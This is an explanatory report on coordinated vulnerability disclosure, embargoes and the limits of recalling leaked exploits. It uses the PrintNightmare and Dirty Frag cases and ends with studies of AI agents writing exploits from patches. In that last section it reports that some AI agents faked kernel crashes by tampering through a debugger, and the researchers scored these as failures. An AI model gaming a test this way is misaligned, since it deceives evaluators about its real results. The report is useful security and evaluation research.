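# Security-relevant material published by mistake: coordinated disclosure, retraction and the limits of recall

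## How security flaws are disclosed and what recalling one would require

Researchers and companies sometimes publish material that helps people break into computers or do other harm, and then try to take it back. The material can be a working attack program, a secret key, a company's source code or a laboratory method. In 2021 security researchers mistakenly posted code that attacked the Windows printing service on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. In 2023 it emerged that Microsoft's AI researchers had left access keys publicly accessible. Biologists faced a related problem in 2011, when reviewers asked two research teams to cut details from bird flu papers they had already written. Software security has detailed written conventions for who should learn of a danger, in what order, and what to do when that order isn't followed.

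### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a public library shows readers their loans on a web page whose address ends in the reader's card number. A reader who changes the last digit sees a stranger's loans, because the program does not check who is logged in. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend to allow. A script that runs through every card number and saves each page is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. A rough version that fetches a single record, written only to convince the library that the problem is real, is a proof of concept. An attacker could use it as effectively as any other exploit.

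The program's supplier removes the vulnerability with a patch, a change to the software that adds the check. Until the patch arrives, the library can switch off the loans page. This is a mitigation, which reduces the danger without removing the flaw.

If hundreds of libraries run the same program, the flaw will also get a CVE number, a public identifier made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. The number lets everyone confirm that they are discussing the same flaw, and it affects who gets protected. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, gives an example in *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used piece of encryption software, fixed a bug in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a vulnerability until May 2016. Companies that had updated to the newest version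 were protected from the flaw eleven months before companies that applied only the fixes with CVE numbers.

### From report to release

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public at an agreed time. Much of the written guidance comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such reports for decades. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), which proposes a protocol for the process, starts from the moment of discovery, when some people know about the flaw and others don't. Those who know repeatedly ask what they should do, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when they have nothing left to do and nobody else needs to be told.

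The finder first reports the flaw to the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the software. A finder who cannot reach the vendor can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor then tries to confirm the report and decides how urgent it is. Householder recommends that a vendor who cannot confirm a report keep it open for a while so the finder can send more evidence.

Next the vendor writes and tests a patch, in private if possible. Open-source projects need some preparation for this because they normally work in public. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends that maintainers set up a channel for reports, a private place to develop patches, a contact who can obtain CVE numbers, and a list of parties to warn in advance. Those parties are mostly distributors, companies that build the software into their own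 products and need time to prepare updates.

On the agreed day, everyone involved releases together the patches, the CVE number and an advisory that describes the flaw and the remedy. The release has to be joint because, as FIRST warns vendors, publishing a fix can reveal the same vulnerability in other companies' products. Anyone can compare the software before and after the change to work out what was wrong, a technique called patch diffing. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* lists such comparisons among the ordinary ways the public learns of a flaw.

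Releasing a patch without announcing the flaw can work for an online service, because the vendor installs the fix on its own machines. Customers have to install patches for other software themselves, and CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* observes that they often put this off without a good reason to act, which is frequently the news that a vulnerability exists. Publishing the flaw therefore helps attackers but also gets the patch installed. Attackers seem to respond quickly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of flaws published by companies with access to the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, cites earlier research in which both disclosures and patch releases raised the frequency of attacks.

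In an internet survey of about 400 researchers cited by FIRST, 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% published everything at once. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined vulnerabilities in Maven, a collection of Java software components, and compared the date of each fixed release with the date on which the US National Vulnerability Database announced the flaw. A fixed release was ready by the time of the announcement in about 82% of cases, with almost no difference between flaws fixed quietly and those fixed in the open. But in the remaining cases, the vulnerability was public for weeks to months before users could install a fix. For AI models, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that even experienced researchers often do not know where to send a report.

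### Embargoes, deadlines and the Traffic Light Protocol

Between the report and the release, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a set time. Finders usually limit how long they will wait. A common limit is ninety days from the report, after which the finder publishes even if the vendor has released no patch. Without a deadline, a vendor could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely while customers remained exposed to anyone else who found it. The ninety days are a convention, however, and have little to do with how long a particular repair takes. CERT/CC notes that complicated flaws take longer to fix, as do simple flaws that affect many products, and that each added party and each extension makes a leak more likely. Embargoes are therefore hardest to keep when they need to be long. In the Dirty Frag case of 2026, someone who had read a Linux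 fix ended an embargo, which raised the question of whether embargoes are still worth keeping.

People under an embargo need a quick way to tell one another what they may pass on. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains. The current labels, which *System for classifying sensitive information* and *Traffic Light Protocol* explain between them, run from closed to open:

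- RED information is for named recipients only, for instance the people present at one meeting.
- AMBER information may travel within the recipient's organisation and to its clients, where they need to know it. The variant AMBER+STRICT keeps it inside the organisation.
- GREEN information may circulate among peers and partner organisations, but not through public channels.
- CLEAR information may go to anyone.

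A label shows what the sender permits, but it cannot stop a recipient from forwarding the file. The security company Akamai dates the protocol to 1999 and describes it as not legally binding. It works because participants choose to follow it. Some vendors do sign confidentiality agreements with their distributors, and FIRST lists the lack of such agreements as a cause of failed coordination.

A vendor can also announce that a fix is coming without describing the flaw. On 28 April 2016 the OpenSSL project told users that patches for several serious defects would arrive on 3 May, which gave them five days to find the affected machines and arrange staff. FIRST suggests that such a notice may name the product, the worst possible impact and the place where the advisory will appear, but should leave out the type of vulnerability and any changes to the code. CERT/CC warns that even this carries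 some risk, because just knowing that a component has a flaw is sometimes enough for a determined person to find it.

### When information leaks early

Leaks often happen in ordinary ways. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* mentions an email copied to someone who did not need it, a person who talks too much at a conference, and a post that announces a newly found flaw without details. People also leak information deliberately. In each case, CERT/CC advises those involved to establish what information leaked, how it got out and how they will respond.

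If a vulnerability becomes public before the planned date, CERT/CC regards the embargo as effectively moot. Everyone involved should be ready to end it immediately and publish whatever advice exists, even if the patch is unfinished. The vendor should speed up its work as much as possible. Even just confirming that it is working on the problem is of some use, because the people running the software can then decide whether to mitigate in the meantime. CERT/CC's list of steps does not include getting the information back.

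FIRST's advice comes a little closer to recall. It advises a vendor to contact a finder who has published early, find out how much has been disclosed, and "express disappointment to the finder yet remain positive" while trying to contain further leaks. Most of its other advice resembles CERT/CC's, such as making the repair a top priority and telling users about mitigations, in an interim advisory if necessary. When the vendor is the source of the leak, which FIRST says is often accidental, it should publish a statement and keep logs good enough to trace the cause.

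The two organisations differ somewhat on punishment. CERT/CC recommends no punitive measures against perceived leakers, although it leaves everyone free to choose future partners. FIRST suggests that groups sharing confidential information could expel a member who leaks. These positions overlap, since expulsion is one way of choosing partners. CERT/CC's caution seems right for accidents in particular, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide a mistake in the hours when the vendor most needs to know about it.

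European Union law now requires some notifications. The Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation on the security of hardware and software products, came into force in December 2024, and most of its requirements will apply from 11 December 2027. Its reporting duties took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, updated 11 September 2026). A manufacturer that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or a severe incident affecting the product's security, must report it (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). The report goes through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 (*Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The duties also cover products already on the market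 before December 2027 (Freshfields, *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026*, 2026).

The EU's duty to report a vulnerability begins when it is actively exploited. A leaked exploit that nobody has yet used does not by itself meet that condition, so a warning before any attack, which is the most useful kind, may still depend on custom. The EU has also allowed for the danger that the reports themselves could spread. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions a December 2025 regulation that sets out when authorities may delay passing on a notification.

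### Six events and their order

Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring, both then at CERT/CC, wanted a way to judge how well a disclosure had gone. In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (2022) they derived a model of every course that a disclosure could take. It has six events, each with a letter:

| Letter | Event | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| V | Vendor aware | The vendor knows that the vulnerability exists |
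| F | Fix ready | The vendor has a fix that users could install |
| D | Fix deployed | The fix is on the vulnerable machines |
| P | Public aware | The public knows that the vulnerability exists |
| X | Exploit public | Someone has published a method in enough detail for others to repeat it |
| A | Attacks observed | Someone has seen attackers use the vulnerability |

Six events can occur in 6! = 720 orders, but three rules exclude most of these. The first is that the vendor must know of a flaw before it can have a fix ready, and the fix must be ready before anyone can deploy it, so V comes before F and F before D. The second is an assumption that vendors know at least as much as the public, so V either comes before P or immediately follows it. The third is that a published exploit informs the public of the flaw, so P either comes before X or immediately follows it. CERT/CC's *Sequences of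 Events and Possible Histories in CVD* lists the 70 orders that remain.

The page gives that number right after the rule about fixes, but the rule about fixes alone leaves 720/6 = 120. The other two rules account for the rest, and the count is easy to check by cases:

- If the vendor knows before the public, and the public knows before an exploit appears, V comes first among the five events other than A. F and D can interleave with P and X in 6 ways, and A can fall in any of 6 places, which makes 36 orders.
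- If the vendor knows first but the exploit is what informs the public, X and P form a single block. There are 3 ways to arrange that block with F and D, and 5 places for A, which makes 15.
- If the public knows first and the vendor learns from it, with the exploit appearing later, P and V form the block, and the same reasoning gives another 15.
- If the exploit informs the public and the vendor together, X, P and V form one block. F and D follow in order, and A has 4 places.

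The total is 36 + 15 + 15 + 4 = 70.

Householder and Spring judge these orders by twelve preferences about which of two events should come first. Nine are that the vendor's awareness, the ready fix and the deployed fix should each come before public awareness, a public exploit and attacks. The other three are that the public should know before an exploit is out and before attacks begin, and that an exploit should become public before attacks begin. This last preference reflects a judgement that attackers have a greater advantage when they are already using a method nobody else has seen; it does not recommend publishing exploits. According to CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, the best order is V, F, D, P, X, A, which satisfies all twelve preferences, and the worst is A, X, P, V, F, D, which satisfies none.

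To separate skill from luck, CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often each preference would hold if, at every point, each permitted next event were equally likely. A fix would be deployed before the public knew of the flaw only about 3.7% of the time. Each of the vendor's three steps competes with two events that would make the flaw public, P and X, so each step comes first with probability 1/3, and all three do with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. Having a fix ready before public awareness requires only two of these steps, so its probability is 1/9, or about 11%. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* reports that Microsoft managed this for 2,610 of the 2,694 vulnerabilities it patched from 2017 to 2020, or 97%. A large company should easily do better than chance, but the comparison does show that the orderly sequence takes work.

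The model also makes it possible to work out exactly what is lost when something is published by mistake. Suppose that the vendor knows of a flaw but has no fix ready, that nobody has observed attacks, and that someone accidentally posts a working exploit. The events so far are V, X, P. Five of the twelve preferences are permanently lost: the fix can no longer be ready or deployed before the public knows or before the exploit is out, and the public did not hear of the flaw before the exploit appeared. Five others are already satisfied, because the vendor knew before all three adverse events, and both the exploit and public awareness came before any attacks. In this model, the vendor can still influence only the remaining two, which are that the fix is ready before attacks begin and that it is deployed before they begin.

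CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model* has no event for deleting a post that contains an exploit. The model represents each event with a letter, which is lower case until the event happens and capital afterwards, and never changes back. Once an exploit is public, no later event can change the fact that it was published. This is partly a matter of definition, and the definition is coarse. The model treats an exploit that was up for four minutes and reached six readers the same as one downloaded all over the world. It also records the order of events but not the time between them, a limit that CERT/CC acknowledges. Deleting an exploit quickly may well reduce the number of people who have it or delay its spread, and a day's delay can matter a great deal to a vendor whose patch is a day away.

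A public exploit does not always lead to attacks. CERT/CC points to ample evidence that most vulnerabilities never have a public exploit and are never attacked. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* describes public exploits and attacks as only loosely linked, because many public exploits are never used in attacks and many attacks rely on unpublished code. So if no attacks follow a deletion, the deletion may not have prevented any.

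### Three things that recall can mean

People who want to recall a publication may be trying to remove the original, remove every copy, or make the copies useless. They can withdraw the original themselves or ask the host to take it down. Full recall means that unintended recipients no longer have the material or can no longer use it. Removing the original achieves that only if nobody copied it first.

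Removing every copy is harder than it sounds, even with excellent cooperation. As an invented illustration, suppose that 300 people downloaded an exploit before its author deleted it, and that each copy will be removed with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. On average three copies remain. To have a 95% chance of removing them all, the author would need a success rate of about 99.98% per copy. And one surviving copy is enough to make more.

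This result depends on the assumption that the copies are removed independently. If all 300 were on one company's servers, a single decision could remove them together, and the chance of complete success would be close to 99%. Real cases presumably fall in between, with many copies on a few cooperative platforms and some on the private machines of people who do not want to cooperate. The calculation also requires someone to know that there are 300 copies, and the number of copies of a public web page is often unknown.

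Copies can also be made useless without being removed. If the material is a secret key, its owner can revoke (cancel) it, which makes every copy useless. If the material is an exploit, a patch protects each machine on which it is installed, however many people hold the exploit. Patching 99% of vulnerable machines protects all of those machines from that exploit, whereas removing 99% of the copies leaves every unpatched machine open to whoever holds the rest. The same success rate therefore gives far more protection when the effort goes into patching, provided that a patch exists and people install it. Knowledge of a dangerous laboratory method usually can't be cancelled as a key can, so protection there depends much more on the choice of what to publish in the first place.

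Even if every copy were removed, the flaw would remain and somebody else could find it, which is called independent rediscovery. FIRST gives the example of httpoxy, a vulnerability in how many web servers pass information to the programs behind them. Someone discovered it in 2001, and others rediscovered it many times over the following years. Vendors didn't investigate it widely until 2016, after an exploit had turned up in real use, and the flaw then received 14 CVE numbers across different products.

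## PrintNightmare, 2021: an exploit posted to GitHub by mistake

In the first half of 2021, researchers at four companies found flaws in the Windows Print Spooler, which queues documents and manages printers. The service runs by default on domain controllers, the servers that check logins for an organisation's whole network, so a flaw in it can put every machine on that network at risk. On 29 June, researchers at one of the four companies, the Shenzhen technology firm Sangfor, published an exploit for a flaw they believed Microsoft had already fixed, but Microsoft had fixed a different one. They deleted the exploit within hours, but other people had already copied it, and Microsoft didn't release a patch until a week later.

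### Three weeks in June

On 8 June Microsoft patched a spooler flaw, CVE-2021-1675, in its regular monthly update. According to Tenable's *CVE-2021-1675* (2021), Microsoft credited researchers at Tencent, AFINE and NSFOCUS with the discovery and rated the flaw low in severity. It classed the flaw as privilege escalation, which lets someone who can already run programs on a machine gain an administrator's powers there. On 21 June Microsoft reclassified it as remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the machine from elsewhere on the network, and raised the severity to critical. According to The Register's *Leaked print spooler exploit lets Windows users remotely execute code as system* (2021), Microsoft did not explain the change.

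Six days later the Chinese security firm QiAnXin tweeted a short clip of a working attack. It withheld the code and technical details to give users more time to install the June update, according to The Record's *PoC exploit accidentally leaks for dangerous Windows PrintNightmare bug* (2021).

Sangfor's researchers had been keeping similar work secret. In a statement after the leak, Sangfor (2021) dated the discovery to March and said that Zhiniang Peng and Xuefeng Li had planned to present it in August at Black Hat USA, a security conference. They had also hoped to use the flaw in the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest, according to their write-up as quoted by The Record. After Microsoft issued a patch and QiAnXin showed an attack, there seemed to be little reason left for secrecy. On 29 June Peng tweeted a link to a GitHub page with a full explanation and a working exploit, which the team named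 PrintNightmare.

Accounts differ on why the team took the page down. Sangfor said other researchers had warned the team that the June patch did not fix the flaw, and that the team then deleted the post and contacted Microsoft. The Record reported on the day of the deletion that the team had realised it was giving away its conference talk. Tenable thought the same, but noted that the team had not confirmed a reason. Peng tweeted about the deletion, telling readers to update Windows or switch off the spooler, and to look out for the talk. It would be odd to recommend the update after just learning that it didn't work, so The Record's version may be closer to the truth for those first hours. But a single tweet is weak evidence, and both motives could have played a part.

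### How two flaws passed for one

Both flaws were in the function that adds printer drivers, the programs that let Windows operate a particular printer. The spooler runs driver code with the highest privileges on the machine, so anyone who can add their own driver can run code with those privileges. CERT/CC, relaying Microsoft's later explanation, described the flaws as two different vulnerabilities that attackers would use in different ways.

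Sangfor's exploit worked over a network, so Microsoft's original description of CVE-2021-1675 as privilege escalation was a hint that the two flaws were separate. After the reclassification of 21 June, the public description matched Sangfor's bug in both the service affected and what an attacker could do, and the researchers took the two to be the same, as Infosecurity Magazine's *PrintNightmare* (2021) explains. CVE numbers are supposed to prevent this kind of confusion, but they can do so only if their descriptions are detailed enough to tell similar flaws apart.

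Vendors have reason to keep such descriptions short, since details also help attackers. Sangfor's researchers did not really need a longer one, because they could have tested their exploit on a fully updated domain controller or asked Microsoft privately. They might have lost their contest entry by reporting the flaw. But if they had reported it when they found it in March, the customary ninety days would have run out by the end of June, when they published anyway, and Microsoft might have noticed that there were two flaws.

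Accounts differed on whether Microsoft had caused the confusion. In an update on 30 June, The Record reported that Microsoft appeared to have bundled two flaws under one CVE number. Microsoft said, in the advisory reproduced in *Microsoft CVE Summary*, that PrintNightmare was "similar but distinct" and had existed before the June update. Either way, only one CVE number was public on 29 June, and Sangfor's researchers had attached it to the wrong bug.

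### Copies, and what people learned from them

Several GitHub users had cloned the page before it disappeared. The Record saw the write-up and the exploit circulating in closed security groups the same day, and expected both to become public again within days. The Register could still find the code in Google's cache and in forks, which are users' own copies of a GitHub project and can stay online after the original is deleted.

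On 30 June the security researcher Matthew Hickey posted a screenshot of the exploit taking full control of a fully patched Windows 2019 domain controller, starting from an ordinary user's account. PortSwigger (2021) reported that researchers at the security company Rapid7 had also confirmed that the public exploits worked on fully patched servers. The June update had closed one route through the driver function but left Sangfor's open. The update may still have stopped the exploit on some machines, since The Register found that the result seemed to depend on how Windows was configured.

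An attacker needed a valid login, but Infosecurity Magazine called this an increasingly low bar because so many stolen credentials are for sale. CERT/CC warned late on 30 June that the June update did not protect against the public exploits.

### A week without a patch

On 1 July, Microsoft gave PrintNightmare its own identifier, CVE-2021-34527, and offered two mitigations. Administrators could disable the spooler, which stopped all printing from the machine. They could instead block incoming print requests, which stopped remote attacks and still allowed printing to a directly attached device, but prevented the machine from acting as a print server. Either option caused little disruption on a domain controller that nobody printed from, but would put an office's print server out of service.

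Microsoft soon warned that attackers were already using the flaw, ITPro reported in *Instructions on how to exploit Windows Print Spooler accidentally leaked* (2021). There was still no patch, so Microsoft could no longer have a fix ready before attacks began, which is one of the two goals the six-event model leaves a vendor after such a leak.

Microsoft released the emergency patch on 6 July, a week after the leak and a week before the next regular release. *Out-of-Band (OOB) Security Update available for CVE-2021-34527* (2021) explained that some packages were not ready and that the company preferred to protect the systems it could. Users of Windows Server 2012, Windows Server 2016 and one older version of Windows 10 waited until the next day. Microsoft even patched Windows 7, which it had stopped supporting in January 2020. The speed of the release may have caused problems, since the technology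 blog BornCity noted early reports that the updates had broken drivers for Zebra label printers.

### Was the patch complete?

Microsoft announced that the patch "fully addresses the public vulnerability". Within hours, several researchers had found ways to bypass it under certain conditions, and CrowdStrike (2021), a security company, concluded that Microsoft's statement was wrong.

The argument concerned Point and Print, a Windows feature that lets a computer fetch a driver from a print server and install it. Some organisations had changed its settings so that users no longer saw a warning when this happened. On those machines the exploit still worked after the patch. Microsoft replied on 8 July, in *Clarified Guidance for CVE-2021-34527 Windows Print Spooler Vulnerability* (2021), that every bypass it had investigated relied on the default having been changed to an insecure setting. It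 told customers to install the patch and then check the settings, which the patch did not alter. CERT/CC recorded that the patch did not stop the exploit on machines with the insecure setting, and that Microsoft considered those machines "vulnerable by design".

The two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether a patch is complete if it leaves a known insecure setting in place. The critics' description was more useful to administrators, because a machine could have the update installed and still be open to attack.

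The US government required federal agencies to change the settings as well as install the patch. On 13 July the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that several groups of attackers were exploiting the flaw, and issued an emergency directive to civilian federal agencies. The directive, *ED 21-04*, gave them until the end of the next day to disable the spooler on every domain controller, patched or not. They had to install the July updates on all Windows machines by 20 July. On machines other than domain controllers, they also had to disable the spooler or tighten the rules for installing drivers.

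Microsoft's support note *KB5005010* says that updates from 10 August onwards by default let only administrators install printer drivers, whatever the Point and Print settings. *PrintNightmare vulnerability weaponized by Magniber ransomware gang* (Cimpanu, 2021) reports that researchers had by then found close to ten related flaws in the spooler.

### Who used the flaw, and with whose code

The earliest named criminal case is from 13 July. CrowdStrike's *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2021) describes attempts in South Korea to use PrintNightmare to install Magniber, ransomware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. CrowdStrike says it blocked the attempts before files were encrypted. Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, later investigated an attack by another ransomware group, Vice Society, and found a file associated with PrintNightmare on the victim's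 systems. Talos writes in one place that the attackers used the flaw and in another that they may have done so.

Russian state-sponsored attackers also used PrintNightmare. In *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access* (2022), the FBI and CISA describe an intrusion at a non-governmental organisation. The attackers guessed the password of a dormant account, got in "as early as May 2021", and then used PrintNightmare to gain administrator's rights. The agencies give no separate date for that last step. The attackers could have used public code if they took it in July or later, but if they took it in May, they had the flaw weeks before Sangfor published anything and must have learned of it another way.

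These reports connect the attacks to the flaw, with some doubt about Vice Society, but not to Sangfor's code. CrowdStrike reported that several different exploits for the spooler were public by 1 July, and that exploit code had been added to Metasploit and Mimikatz, two widely used attack tools. Later attackers therefore did not need to have seen the original GitHub page.

There is better evidence that the leak led to more public exploits. CERT/CC distinguishes the original exploit code from an updated version that achieved the same result through a second function, so somebody evidently built on the published code. The leak probably made the July and August attacks easier or brought them forward, but how much it contributed is unknown. QiAnXin had shown a remote attack on the spooler before Sangfor published, and skilled attackers could have studied the June patch for ideas even without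 the leak.

The flaw might well have come out that summer anyway, because the Black Hat talk was due on 4 August. If Peng and Li had waited for it, still believing that Microsoft had fixed their bug, they could have made the same mistake in front of a larger audience. Peng, Li and Lee (2021) still covered PrintNightmare in the talk, *Diving in to spooler*, four weeks after the emergency patch.

### What the deletion achieved

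The deletion probably gained very little time. Private copies were circulating on 29 June and several exploits were public by 1 July, so the deletion made working code harder to get for two days at most. Microsoft needed seven days to release the first patches, and its customers needed longer to install them. Nobody can say how many people the deletion kept from getting the code, because there is no count of those who already had it.

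The surviving copies also did some good. Testers needed the exploit to show that patched servers were still vulnerable, and CISA checked various proofs of concept before it issued its directive. If the deletion had removed every copy before anyone ran a test, administrators would have gone on trusting the June update unless Sangfor or Microsoft had spoken up. Meanwhile, anyone who had found the flaw independently could have kept exploiting it, as the Russian group may already have been doing in May.

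Deleting the page was still the right decision, because the researchers had almost nothing to lose by it and even a small chance of slowing an attacker was worth having. The page contained a full explanation and a ready-made exploit, and people were sharing the link. Each further hour online would have brought new readers, including some without the contacts to get a private copy. The researchers also could not know on 29 June how far the copies had spread or how long a patch would take.

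The message that accompanied the deletion was a bigger problem. Peng offered updating Windows and disabling the spooler as alternatives, but only disabling the spooler was reliable. An administrator who chose to update would have felt safe but remained exposed. A plain statement that the June patch did not stop this exploit would have helped more than the deletion did, but CERT/CC did not publish one until late the next day.

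## Dirty Frag, 2026: a Linux embargo ended by someone who read the fix

Unlike Sangfor's researchers, who published an exploit before a patch existed, the Linux developers in the Dirty Frag case published only a patch, as they do every day. An outsider read it, worked out which flaw it fixed and posted an exploit on 7 May 2026, the first day of a planned five-day embargo. The finder of the flaw then released a full description and a second, stronger exploit. The developers could not delete the material that had revealed the flaw, because it was the fix.

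### Eight days from report to exploit

The kernel is the central program of Linux. It controls the hardware and decides what each user may do. Most people get it in a distribution, such as Ubuntu, Debian or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which combines the kernel with other software. A fix therefore has to pass from the kernel's developers to the distributions before most users can install it.

Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel's networking code that together let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Hyunwoo Kim, the researcher who discovered them, traces the older one to January 2017. Kim explains in *Dirty Frag* that the search began with Copy Fail, a related kernel flaw published shortly before. The security firm Theori had found Copy Fail with the help of AI tools, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*.

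In *Dirty Frag*, Laovakul and Pawanawiwat reconstructed the dates from Kim's write-up and the public archives. Kim reported one flaw to the kernel's private security list on 29 April and the other on 30 April. On the same days, proposed fixes appeared on netdev, the public mailing list where developers review changes to the networking code. Nine hours after the second report, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same flaw. Chen also proposed the version of the fix that developers merged into the networking code on 7 May.

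Kim told linux-distros, the private list that distributions use to prepare for coming disclosures, only at this point. The embargo was to last until 12 May. Kim and the distributions agreed that if anyone else published an exploit before then, Kim would publish everything. Someone else published one the same day Kim told the list.

A researcher who posts as SiCk soon came forward on oss-security, a public list about flaws in open-source software. Brad Spengler, who often points out kernel changes that look like unannounced security fixes, had drawn attention to this one and likened it to Copy Fail. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, described reading the change, recognising what an attacker could do with the old code, and writing an exploit. SiCk had no contact with anyone under the embargo, did not know when it would end, and apologised to Kim for undermining the work. Sam James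 thanked SiCk for correcting people who had assumed that an insider leaked the flaw, and added that the episode showed how quickly people were turning fixes into exploits (James, 2026).

SiCk claimed only that at least one of the exploits in circulation came from the public fix. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), from the security blog Rants of a deranged squirrel, treats SiCk's exploit as the one that ended the embargo. The Record reported at the time that nobody knew who the third party was. The dates fit SiCk's account, and nobody seems to have offered a different one.

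### Publishing the rest

Kim released the write-up and a working exploit on 7 May, at the request of the distributions' maintainers. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat defend the decision, arguing that once someone had published a partial reconstruction, administrators were better off with one authoritative account than with second-hand summaries. The write-up also explained how to mitigate the flaw by switching off the affected parts of the kernel. This cut off some encrypted network connections but would have had little effect on most machines that didn't use them.

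However, Kim's exploit worked on machines where SiCk's did not. SiCk had used only one of the flaws, which depends on an operation that Ubuntu sometimes blocks. When that operation was blocked, Kim's exploit switched to the other flaw. On 8 May, Greg KH (2026) reported in *Dirty Frag*, on behalf of the kernel's security team, that the latest stable kernels fixed the flaw SiCk had used, but that no released kernel yet fixed the other one. Kim could have published the description and the mitigation and held back the part of the exploit that used the unfixed flaw. That might have protected some Ubuntu users for a few days, but it might also have achieved very little, since the proposed fix for that flaw had been on netdev since 29 April, where anyone could study it.

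In the six-event model's terms, an exploit became public after the vendor knew of the flaws but before users had a fix to install, as with PrintNightmare. Linux was still in a much better position than Microsoft had been, because its developers had already written and reviewed one of the two fixes. Stable kernels containing that fix were available the next day, whereas Microsoft had needed a week. Distributions then had to build their own updates. By 8 May, according to The Record, AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches and mitigations, and SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon Linux were working on theirs. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat instead list Ubuntu among the distributions still working on them.

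### Why a fix gives away the flaw

In patch diffing, a comparison tool lists what a fix changed, and the analyst then works out what the old version allowed that the new one blocks. In the library program described earlier, the fix would add a few lines that check whether the card number belongs to the person logged in, so anyone who reads them can tell that the old program didn't check.

With closed software such as Windows, the analyst has only the compiled program, which lacks most of the names and comments the programmers wrote in the source code, and must first work out what the changed instructions do. Tools for this have improved steadily. Open-source projects save the analyst that step because they publish every change, called a commit, in readable form, normally with a message explaining the reason for it.

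The kernel's developers can't easily leave the explanation out, because a change has to pass public review before they accept it, and reviewers need to know the problem to judge whether the change solves it. In the Dirty Frag case, Laovakul and Pawanawiwat found that the names of the vulnerable functions and a description of the missing safeguard were in netdev's archive a week before any distribution received a warning. They conclude that the embargo never protected the flaw itself and at most kept Kim's finished exploit out of circulation.

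The developers have a reason for working this way. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the project's instructions for reporting flaws, warns that a small closed group is less likely to find the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and can test less. Developers also long relied on the sheer number of changes to keep a quiet fix from being noticed. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in a 2026 talk that most of the time nobody used to work out what such a fix was for. But *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* reports that a week before the talk, a blog post had explained the implications of one within three hours.

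The rules of the two private lists add to the problem. According to the Linux kernel's instructions, an embargo on linux-distros runs from the first message to that list, whether or not a fix exists. The kernel's own security team starts counting only when a fix is available, and will then hold it for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases. The instructions therefore strongly recommend that finders not contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix, so that the distributions' embargo doesn't run out while developers are still working on one. But this also means that the distributions, which have to prepare the updates, may hear of a flaw later than a stranger who reads netdev. Kim's sequence of reports matched these instructions.

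Embargoes had broken like this before. According to the blog Rants of a deranged squirrel, one vendor quietly put fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws, into its public code while other vendors were still waiting. The OpenBSD project published its repair for KRACK, a set of flaws in Wi-Fi encryption, before other vendors were ready. The blog also describes a failed recall in November 2023, when Phoenix Technologies published its advisory on the LogoFAIL flaws eight days early and later removed it.

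### How fast AI systems write exploits

SiCk did not mention using AI, and experts have long been able to do this work by hand. AI systems let many more people do it, and sooner. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, measured part of the process. They took 100 kernel flaws that researchers in a Google reward programme had already shown to be exploitable. For each one, they gave an AI agent the fix and a virtual machine running the kernel as it was just before the fix, and asked it to write a program that triggered the flaw and crashed the kernel. The agent could read the code, run programs and inspect the kernel's memory, but could not search the internet.

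With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent succeeded in 56 of the 100 cases. An attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average, and every success came within 34 minutes. If the failed attempts count towards the cost of the successful ones, each success took about

19.3 × 100 / 56 ≈ 35 minutes

and cost about $7. A second run succeeded in 52 cases, and further runs on the remaining failures brought the total to 64.

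The model might have been reproducing exploits from its training data, so Pu and colleagues compared flaws fixed before that data ended with flaws fixed afterward. The model solved 59% of the earlier cases and 52% of the later ones, a difference small enough to be chance. In four cases across the two models tested, agents faked crashes by tampering with the kernel through the debugger, and the researchers counted these as failures. The agent did much worse on flaws that depend on the exact timing of several operations, solving only 7 of 24, but Dirty Frag is not a flaw of this kind.

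A crash proves that the agent has reached the flaw, but taking control of the machine requires more work. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could turn recent security patches into working attacks. Anthropic reported that the model produced 8 exploits from 18 patches for the Firefox browser, and 8 that took full control of a machine from 21 patches for the Windows kernel. The model had no source code for Windows, so it had to do the harder kind of patch diffing.

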